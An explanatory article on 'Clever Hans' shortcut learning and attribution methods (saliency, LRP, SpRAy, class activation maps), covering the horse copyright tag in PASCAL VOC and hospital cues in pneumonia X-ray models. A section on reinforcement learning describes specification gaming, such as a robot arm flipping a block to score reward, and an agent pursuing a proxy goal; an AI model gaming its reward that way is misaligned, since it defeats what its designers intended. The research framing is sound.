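# Clever Hans shortcuts found by attribution methods, and the comparison with goal misgeneralization

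## Shortcuts, attribution maps and proxy goals

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, and for a time some reputable scientists believed he could. Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that gives right answers by relying on something other than what it should recognise. They have found such models with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to one of a model's outputs. Some people infer that these methods could also show when a trained agent, such as a game-playing program, has learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

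### The horse and his questioners

Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot. He seemed to add and divide, read words off placards, know the weekday of a date and pick the discordant note out of a chord. Schillings, a zoologist, could get correct answers while von Osten was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched the horse and found no trick.

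The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who had sat on the commission, then led a longer inquiry, in which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst describes them in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English version of his 1907 German book. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. The experimenters showed Hans cards with numbers on them, sometimes hiding the number from everyone else present. Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the problems with the answers known. Pfungst alternated trials with known and unknown answers so that tiredness could not explain the horse's failures.

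Next he varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the trials in which the questioner was certainly out of his sight, and in 89% of those in which the questioner had stepped into view. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in more than a third of the trials whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right in 72% of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse seemed not to need his eyes.

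So the cue was visual, and Pfungst found it by observing von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, von Osten's head jerked upward a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know that he was doing this. Stopwatch timings suggested that the jerk came before Hans stopped and was not a response to it, though the timings were irregular for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst settled the matter by making the movements on purpose, writing that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation." He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

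People had watched for months without finding the cue. Stumpf, who had himself expected a faint whisper, reports in his introduction to the book that even spectators who had learned what kind of movement to expect still said there was nothing to see. Close observation found the head jerk only after the experiments had narrowed down where to look, and it took a further experiment to show that the jerk was the cause.

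### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

A neural network learning to sort images is somewhat like Clever Hans, because training favours right answers and many different rules can produce them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails on data that differ systematically from both. Its toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it has learned locations instead of shapes.

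Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training images identifies shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on the observer, however obvious it may seem to a human. The rule a network learns also depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, could not have learned the location rule because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture.

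Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one pool of data at random, so that whatever regularity holds in the pool holds on both sides of the split. If two rules disagree on a fraction d of the inputs that a source yields, their expected accuracies on a test from that source can differ by at most d. For the stars and moons, location and shape never disagree, d is zero, and a million more test images would change nothing. (Overfitting is another matter. An overfitted model fails on fresh data from the same source, and an ordinary test set catches it.)

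In real collections, d is small but not zero. Suppose that in 98% of a set of photographs, grass and cows are either both present or both absent. A detector that responds only to grass then scores 98%, which looks like success. Grass here is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label without being what the label is about. The exceptions, such as cows on a beach, could in principle expose the detector, but there may be too few of them to matter. Developers choose between models using validation data set aside for that purpose. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting such models and found that the scarcity of exceptions in the validation data made this choice unreliable.

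Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing for shortcuts under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets later. This works only if somebody has thought of the right shift. A developer who suspects that a model uses grass to recognize cows can test it on photos of cows on beaches. Without such a suspicion, the developer first needs some other way to find out what the model might be relying on.

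### What a gradient map measures

Attribution methods offer such a way. An attribution map is a picture of the scores, drawn over the image, and the simplest kind is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. An image classifier computes a score for every class it can name and chooses the class with the highest. Imagine first that the score for "horse" were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values,

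S(I) = w·I + b,

where I is the image written out as a long list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight would then give the importance of its pixel. The score of a deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a curve near the point where it touches. The weights of that approximation are the gradient,

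w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀,

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. A single backward pass through the network yields all these rates at once. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs, keep the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel, and draw the result as brightness.

A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would move this score, for this image, by a relatively large amount. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at", which claims much more than the calculation supports. One reason is that the gradient only describes small changes. Suppose a score equals the sum of two pixel values, capped at 1, and both pixels have the value 1. A slight change to either pixel leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. But setting both to 0 lowers the score to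 0. The map would be dark at both pixels even though the score depends on them.

An attribution map also marks locations in an image without identifying which properties matter there. Brightness around a horse's legs might come from the legs, the grass between them or the sharpness of an edge, and a person has to guess which. If the map shows only absolute values, it also doesn't distinguish pixels whose increase would raise the score from those whose increase would lower it. Each map covers only one image, so finding a general rule that the model follows requires looking at many maps or having some way to sort them.

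A person must again decide whether a highlighted feature is legitimate. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. For a Clever Hans predictor this expectation is false, so the maps can expose the shortcut by highlighting pixels where no person would think to look. However, a bright patch outside the object is not always a sign of a shortcut. Even with five guesses per image, their method was wrong on 46.4% of the test images, though part of that error came from wrong class labels and from the step that turned a map into a box.

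Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, and later methods compute the scores differently. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer, where each value covers a larger patch of the image, so its heat map is coarser. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score itself back through the network, layer by layer, distributing it among the pixels.

A gradient is in one sense an experiment, since it measures how the real model's output responds to a change in its input. But that change is vanishingly small, whereas Pfungst's blinders greatly changed what Clever Hans could see. An attribution map is better understood as a way to identify features the model might be relying on. The equivalent of Pfungst's check is an intervention test, in which researchers remove the suspected feature, or paste it in where it does not belong, and measure whether the output changes.

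### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that acts repeatedly in an environment and whose actions affect what it meets next. Training does not give the agent the correct action. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward over time. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions based on what it observes. The value function is the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. A position in a game may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because a win is likely to follow. Many systems learn both together, using the value function (the critic) to guide changes to the policy (the actor). The two need not agree, so a map of the critic's output shows what raises the estimate of future reward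 but does not establish what makes the agent choose a particular action, such as turning left.

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in agents that resembles a shortcut. After a distribution shift, the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal during training but no longer does. This happens even though the training reward was correct throughout. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

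*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which varies between episodes. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, so following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order required the same behaviour. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered round obstacles skilfully, but it repeatedly incurred penalties, even though it could observe them.

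When the experimenters turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. This failure also follows a distribution shift, but it is plain incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization, because no goal would explain the behaviour. Incompetence also usually loses less reward. Shah and colleagues report that an agent that stands still or moves at random in this game normally ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that follows the wrong bot ends far below zero.

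In specification gaming, the designers wrote down the wrong reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which scored well on the reward as written. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a proxy goal, by contrast, scores poorly on the reward it trained on once the situation has changed.

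Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of a shortcut to agents, but their example, a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, is specification gaming. A proxy goal seems more similar to a shortcut. The labels on the stars and moons were all correct, as were the rewards for the spheres. In both cases the training data were consistent with two rules, and the system learned the unintended one. However, Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their definition does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal, so an attribution method might have no single thing to find.

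High reward in training cannot rule out a proxy goal, for the same reason that a test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut. With classifiers, attribution maps could lead people to suspect a shortcut from ordinary images, before anyone had thought of the shift that would make the model fail. Could they also point to an agent's proxy goal while it and the intended goal still lead to the same actions?

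## The copyright tag on photographs of horses

A well-known Clever Hans predictor learned from photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images with labels for 20 kinds of object. Researchers used the collection for years to compare image classifiers. Its makers gathered the images automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures carried a small copyright tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organizers nor the participants of the PASCAL VOC competition noticed the tags for many years.

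*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) first reported that a classifier was relying on the tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gave the fullest account of the case, alongside a study of agents playing Atari games.

### Two classifiers with nearly equal scores

The 2019 study compares two classifiers. The Fisher vector model, an older type, takes many small patches from a greyscale version of the image, describes the edges in each, and compares these descriptions with 256 typical patterns from the training photographs. It summarizes the comparison for the whole image, for each of three strips, and for each of four quarters. The score for each kind of object is a weighted sum of the resulting numbers.

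The other classifier is a deep neural network that had already learned to distinguish 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on PASCAL VOC photographs from 2012.

They tested both models on the 2007 test photographs and measured average precision. To calculate it for horses, they ranked all the photographs by their "horse" score. Average precision is 100% if every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one, and it falls as pictures without horses rank above pictures with them.

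| Class | Fisher vector model (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The two models score almost the same on horses. In hindsight, the Fisher vector model's horse score looks odd because the model did so much worse on cows, sheep and dogs, but people seldom investigate a good score. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets had a copyright tag, so a rule that used the tag worked on both.

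### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides up a score

To find out what each model was relying on, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had introduced. A neuron in a network adds up contributions from the neurons below it and applies a simple function to the sum. Write z_ij for the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually the activity of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its score. It then works downwards, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

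R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

The fraction in brackets is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i. These shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. When the procedure reaches the pixels, their relevances add up to the score the model gave the image:

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

Suppose an invented network has three inputs, each equal to 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent: a tag, a horse's outline and grass. Two neurons, A and B, sit between these inputs and the "horse" score:

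A = 3·tag + 1·horse
B = 1·horse + 1·grass
score = 2·A + 1·B.

With all three features present, A is 4, B is 2 and the score is 10. Working backwards from the score, A gets a relevance of 8 and B gets 2, because those are the amounts they contributed. The tag supplied three quarters of A's sum, so it receives 6 of A's 8, and the horse receives the other 2. B's relevance splits evenly, with 1 for the horse and 1 for the grass. In total, the tag receives 6, the horse 3 and the grass 1, which add up to the score of 10.

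If we remove the tag, A falls to 1 and the score to 4. The drop of 6 equals the tag's relevance, but only because this network behaves like a plain weighted sum. Suppose instead that A passes on only the amount by which its sum exceeds 2. With all three features present, A is 2 and the score is 6. LRP gives the tag 3, the horse 2 and the grass 1. Without the tag, A's sum is only 1, so A passes on nothing and the score drops by 4 to 2, although the tag's relevance was 3. LRP divides up the score the image received, and it doesn't in general predict what the score would be if part of the image were different.

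LRP does avoid one weakness of the gradient. If a score depends on the sum of two pixels and that sum has reached a cap, the gradient is zero at both pixels, but LRP gives each of them half of the score.

In practice the rule needs adjusting because contributions can be negative. If positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the relevances become very large. For the Fisher vector model, Lapuschkin and colleagues added a small constant to the denominator where this could happen, so the total stays only approximately constant there. For the neural network, they handled positive and negative contributions separately. The positive contributors to a neuron share out twice its relevance and the negative contributors share out minus one times its relevance, so the total is unchanged.

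The last step also differed because the Fisher vector model describes whole patches. The researchers spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes that model's maps blurrier than the neural network's, regardless of what the two models rely on.

### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

For a tagged photograph of a horse, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures in the collection. When they averaged the maps for all the horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's average was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, and the neural network's was brightest around the centre.

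When the tag was edited out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized a horse. The bright area in the corner disappeared from its attribution map, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's decision and map hardly changed.

Just as Pfungst had made the head movements on purpose, the researchers deliberately pasted the copyright tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly classified the original picture as containing no horse, but with the tag added, it classified the picture as a horse.

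These tests on individual photographs show that the tag can decide the outcome, but not how often it does. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall, the share of actual horses that a model finds, on test pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector model's recall was considerably higher on the tagged pictures, while the neural network's was largely the same on both. The tagged pictures came from the same horse-themed archive and might have been easier in some other way, but then one would expect the neural network to do better on them too.

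The Fisher vector model had another shortcut besides the tag. Its maps for boats highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture. Boats below the horizon often received negative relevance because they covered some of the water, so the model treated parts of boats as evidence against a boat. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane, while the neural network's map still followed the outline of the wreck.

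Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the two models differed. The Fisher vector model computes separate numbers for each part of the image, so it can easily give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The 2007 training set was also small and not very varied. The neural network benefited from earlier training on ImageNet, whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel", a colour of horse. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate their effects, since the models differed in design, in earlier training and in the PASCAL VOC photographs they learned from.

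A neural network can learn to use the tag to recognize horses. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisits the 2007 photographs with networks that have a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Each set of weights drawn from that range gives its own relevance map. For one tagged picture, 95% of the maps showed the tag contributing strongly to "horse". For another picture, the maps highlighted the rider.

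### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps for a whole dataset so that a person can inspect the groups instead of each map.

SpRAy first computes an LRP map for every picture of a class. It then shrinks each map to the same size, here a 20 by 20 grid, by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave qualitatively similar results.

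Next, SpRAy links every map to the maps most similar to it. The number of these neighbours is roughly the logarithm of the number of maps. Let w_ij be 1 if there is a link between maps i and j, and 0 if there is none. These numbers form a table W. A second table, D, has the number of links of each map on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The difference between the two,

L = D − W,

is the graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. To see why, give each map i some number v_i. Then

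vᵀLv = the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all linked pairs of maps.

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If all the maps are linked, directly or through other maps, they must all have the same number. If they form two groups with no link between them, each group can have its own number. So the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

Real groups are seldom completely separate. If six maps form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a single link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is still zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 indicates two loosely connected groups. SpRAy looks for such a jump, known as an eigengap. It uses a normalized version of L so that one can compare classes with different numbers of pictures. A standard clustering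 algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person examines the groups, often using a two-dimensional plot that puts similar maps close together.

For the Fisher vector model's horse maps, this procedure found four strategies:

- a horse and rider;
- a tag in portrait pictures;
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- a tag in landscape pictures.

The two tag strategies are the same shortcut. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and the tag presumably ended up in different cells once portrait and landscape maps were resized to the same dimensions. A person is also needed to see that the bright patches in a group lie over hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues' description of SpRAy as "semi-automated" therefore fits better than their statement that it summarizes the strategies "without any human interaction".

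The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves, and the resulting groups reflected the general structure and colours of the scene. The tag covers too few pixels to affect that grouping much. In the Fisher vector model's maps, the tag could account for most of the relevance, so the tagged pictures formed separate groups.

SpRAy can also suggest which classes to examine first. A small second eigenvalue means that a class's maps nearly split into separate groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the Fisher vector model's 20 classes by this eigenvalue, "horse" came first and "boat" second. This is encouraging, but it was only a check on the method, because they already knew about both shortcuts.

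Attribution maps can help show whether a model relies on hurdles to detect horses, which a comparison of scores leaves open. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles. They could have been using the hurdles or the tall, narrow outline of a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump. The neural network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and only the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the hurdle.

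### Blue borders around aeroplanes

SpRAy found one unsuspected shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing it. When they ranked the classes by their second eigenvalue, "aeroplane" came third, and there were large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues. One small group of aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges of the image.

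The edges came from how the researchers prepared the images. The network accepts only square inputs, but most photographs are wider than they are tall. The researchers had therefore scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing rows by repeating the pixels at its border. A 4:3 photograph becomes 256 by 192 pixels, which leaves 64 rows to fill before the final crop. When the photograph shows an aeroplane against a clear sky, the added rows form smooth blue bands, and the network had learned to treat these bands as evidence for an aeroplane.

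An earlier measure had not revealed that the bands added to the neural network's score for aeroplanes. For every class, Lapuschkin and colleagues had divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the objects by that of the pixels inside them, using boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. A high ratio suggests that a model relies on the surroundings. The network's ratio for aeroplanes was low because most of the evidence still came from the aeroplanes themselves, and averaging over the class hid the bands' contribution.

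To test the suspicion, the researchers filled the missing area in other ways and recorded how the "aeroplane" score changed. On pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average score. Random noise, which is least like a smooth band, lowered it the most, followed by one random colour per picture, then sky blue. With noise at the edges, the bright borders disappeared from the maps, while the central part containing the photograph barely changed.

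They then repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes. Sky-blue filling raised the "aeroplane" score. Noise lowered it, as did mirroring the photograph at its edges or cropping it to a square, both of which tend to put more structure at the border. Filling with a constant colour had a stronger effect in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, where the bands lie at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait pictures, where they lie at the sides. This would be expected if the network had learned from aeroplanes photographed in landscape format against the sky.

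This is better evidence than the edited horse and car pictures, because it covers thousands of images and the score changed in the expected direction in several comparisons. But some of the alternatives changed more than the border. Cropping, for example, also enlarges whatever is in the middle of the picture.

### Why the tag was easy to recognize

The corner of the picture containing the tag had almost nothing else in it, so when that corner of the attribution map was bright, the tag was almost certainly the feature responsible.

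The tag also appeared in nearly the same place every time, which made it visible in the average map and helped SpRAy group the tagged pictures. A cue whose position varied between pictures would leave only a faint blur in the average map, and the individual maps might be too different to group.

Anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, but other cues are more debatable. Boats are usually on water, so someone looking at the Fisher vector model's boat maps might reasonably regard the water as useful context, though that context is missing when a boat is on a trailer. The blue bands around the aeroplanes look like sky, which may be why the researchers overlooked them when they inspected the maps by hand.

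Finally, the tag was easy to test. Removing it changed a few pixels in a corner and left the horse as it was, so hardly anything else could have caused the change in the model's decision. The same test is harder to interpret for a boat on water, because removing the water means replacing much of the picture.

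## Hospital markers in pneumonia X-ray models

The cue behind a shortcut can be spread over the whole image, unlike a copyright tag in one corner of a photograph. Chest X-rays from different hospitals differ in many small ways, and a network can use these differences to recognize the hospital and diagnose pneumonia more accurately on some test sets. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

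### Three hospitals and one diagnosis

The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 of the X-rays, and 1.2% of them were labeled "pneumonia". Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, with a pneumonia rate of 34.2%. Indiana University's patient network supplied 3,807, with a rate of 1.0%, or 39 cases.

Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels, taken from radiologists' written reports, also differed. At Mount Sinai, a case counted as pneumonia if the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility.

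The researchers used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about seven million weights, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They trained one version on X-rays from NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both. No patient's images appeared in both the training and the test data. They used X-rays from Indiana only for testing, to see how the models performed on a hospital absent from their training data.

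They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
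|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other network's hospital. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana's 39 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH-trained network there is 0.644 to 0.807.

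The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at Indiana. That was still the highest score any network reached at Indiana, so pooling the training data may well have helped. But the 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set, it correctly cleared 71% of the other X-rays in the pooled test, but only 23% at NIH and 45% at Mount Sinai. A radiologist works at one hospital, so nobody would have seen the pooled accuracy in practice, even at the two hospitals that supplied the training data.

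### How the hospital predicts the diagnosis

A network can do better on the pooled test than on either half because the pooled test also compares X-rays from different hospitals. For example, hospital A might have 100 X-rays, 30 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B might have 100, one of which does. A rule could give every X-ray from A a high score and every X-ray from B a low one, using nothing else in the image.

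There are 31 X-rays with pneumonia and 169 without, which makes 5,239 pairs. In 30 × 99 = 2,970 of them, the pneumonia case is from A and the other X-ray is from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 30 × 70 + 1 × 99 = 2,199 pairs, both X-rays are from the same hospital and the scores tie. The remaining 70 pairs, with the pneumonia case from B and the other X-ray from A, come out wrong. The AUC is therefore

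(2,970 + 2,199 / 2) / 5,239 ≈ 0.78,

although the rule cannot distinguish a sick patient from a healthy one within either hospital.

Suppose a network still ranks every X-ray from A above every X-ray from B, but ranks 75% of the pairs within each hospital correctly. Its AUC is 0.75 at each hospital, but its AUC on the pooled test is (2,970 + 0.75 × 2,199) / 5,239, or about 0.88.

Zech and colleagues applied the simple rule to their own data and got an AUC of 0.861 using only the hospital. The same calculation also accounts for the network's measured pooled AUC of about 0.93. The network would get that score if it ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and kept its measured accuracy within each hospital.

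To use this rule, a network must recognize the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and on test images it correctly identified 99.95% of the X-rays from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that distinguished four public chest X-ray collections almost perfectly. They also found that networks trained on one collection were much less accurate on the others. One trained on the NIH collection had an average AUC of 0.921 there and between 0.516 and 0.723 on the other three, though differences in labelling probably explain part of the gap.

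Confining a model to one hospital does not remove the problem. Another network correctly identified the department for every portable X-ray in a Mount Sinai test set, with 5,805 images from the inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department was also somewhat predictive of the diagnosis.

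These results show that a network could use the hospital to predict pneumonia, but not that the pneumonia network did. Its high pooled score might instead reflect Mount Sinai's patients looking sicker. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also scored higher on the pooled test (0.862) than on either hospital's images alone (0.802 and 0.717), and it could not have learned that the hospitals had different pneumonia rates because it never saw an NIH image in training.

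### Changing the pneumonia rates

To test whether the network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates in men and women, but the groups differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each group and tested it on new patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana X-rays.

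| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same mixture | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own mixture. With the most unequal rates, sorting X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. Every network trained on unequal rates did significantly better on its own mixture than the network trained on equal rates did on its mixture, but significantly worse at Indiana than on its own mixture.

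Moving most of the pneumonia cases to NIH raised the AUC on the mixture to 0.849. It should have fallen if the pooled score was high only because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker. The rise was smaller than when most of the cases were moved to Mount Sinai, so the patients' appearance may still have contributed.

The evidence that accuracy at Indiana fell as the rates became more unequal is weaker. The confidence intervals overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the network in the top row and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, also reports that when each network caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases at Indiana, the balanced network cleared 4.8% of the pneumonia-free X-rays and the one in the top row cleared 10.2%. This is the reverse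 of what the AUCs would suggest, but with so few cases, a single unusual X-ray can change these percentages a great deal.

Almost all the pneumonia cases in the extreme groups came from one hospital, so the network had a narrower range of examples to learn from. This could have reduced its accuracy elsewhere even if it did not use the hospital as a cue, but it would not explain why accuracy on the same mixture went up.

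### What the class activation maps highlighted

Zech and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of an X-ray showed which hospital it came from. They used class activation maps, an attribution method that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. In the networks this method suits, the last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of cells and records how strongly each of many visual patterns appears in each cell. The network then adds up each pattern's activity over the grid and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these totals.

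Let f_k(cell) be the activity of pattern k in a cell, and w_k the weight of that pattern for the class. The score is

S = Σ_k w_k · Σ_cells f_k(cell).

Since the order of addition does not matter, one can add up the patterns within each cell first:

M(cell) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(cell), so that S = Σ_cells M(cell).

The class activation map shows the values M(cell) drawn over the image. If a cell contains one pattern with activity 3 and weight 2, and another with activity 1 and weight −4, it contributes 6 − 4 = 2 to the score. As with LRP, the contributions add up to the score, but they come from cells instead of pixels.

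The grid in the X-ray study was only 7 by 7, so each cell corresponded to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Zhou and colleagues had found that such a coarse grid locates objects poorly. When they gave one network a 14 by 14 grid, its error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, though it classified images slightly less well.

Zech and colleagues made these maps for the network that identified the hospital, not for the one that diagnosed pneumonia. For 100 NIH X-rays, they calculated the probability of "NIH" that each cell would give on its own. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95%, and the count ranged from 21 to 49 across images. The evidence was especially strong in the corners, but it covered most of the picture. The count may exaggerate the spread somewhat, because a cell in such a late layer also responds to pixels well outside its own square, so several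 cells can pick up the same feature.

The first kind of map was little help in finding a particular cue because it was bright nearly everywhere, so the researchers made a second kind for individual X-rays. They subtracted the other two hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell, then subtracted the average over the image. This removes evidence that is spread evenly and leaves the places that stand out. These maps highlighted a small metal token in the corner, which technicians place on the patient to mark the left or right side. The tokens often differed between hospitals.

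A metal token is easy to recognize once a map highlights it, but the network's other cues are harder to identify. Zech and colleagues suggest that these cues include differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their X-rays. A bright cell over a lung does not show whether the network responded to the compression or to the lung. In the X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department, black and white were reversed, so that air appeared white, and the researchers noticed this only when they examined the images by hand. A network that relied on the reversal could produce a map that was bright all over, since the reversal changes every pixel. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) note in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that the evidence is mixed on whether explanation methods can detect such false cues.

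### What the maps added to the other tests

Delzer and Bender say the pneumonia network based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the images. The maps don't establish this, because they show a different network using the tokens to identify the hospital. The experiment with unequal rates shows that pneumonia networks learned to use the hospital, but not which features they recognized it by. Covering the tokens and measuring whether the pneumonia score changed would have directly tested whether the networks relied on them.

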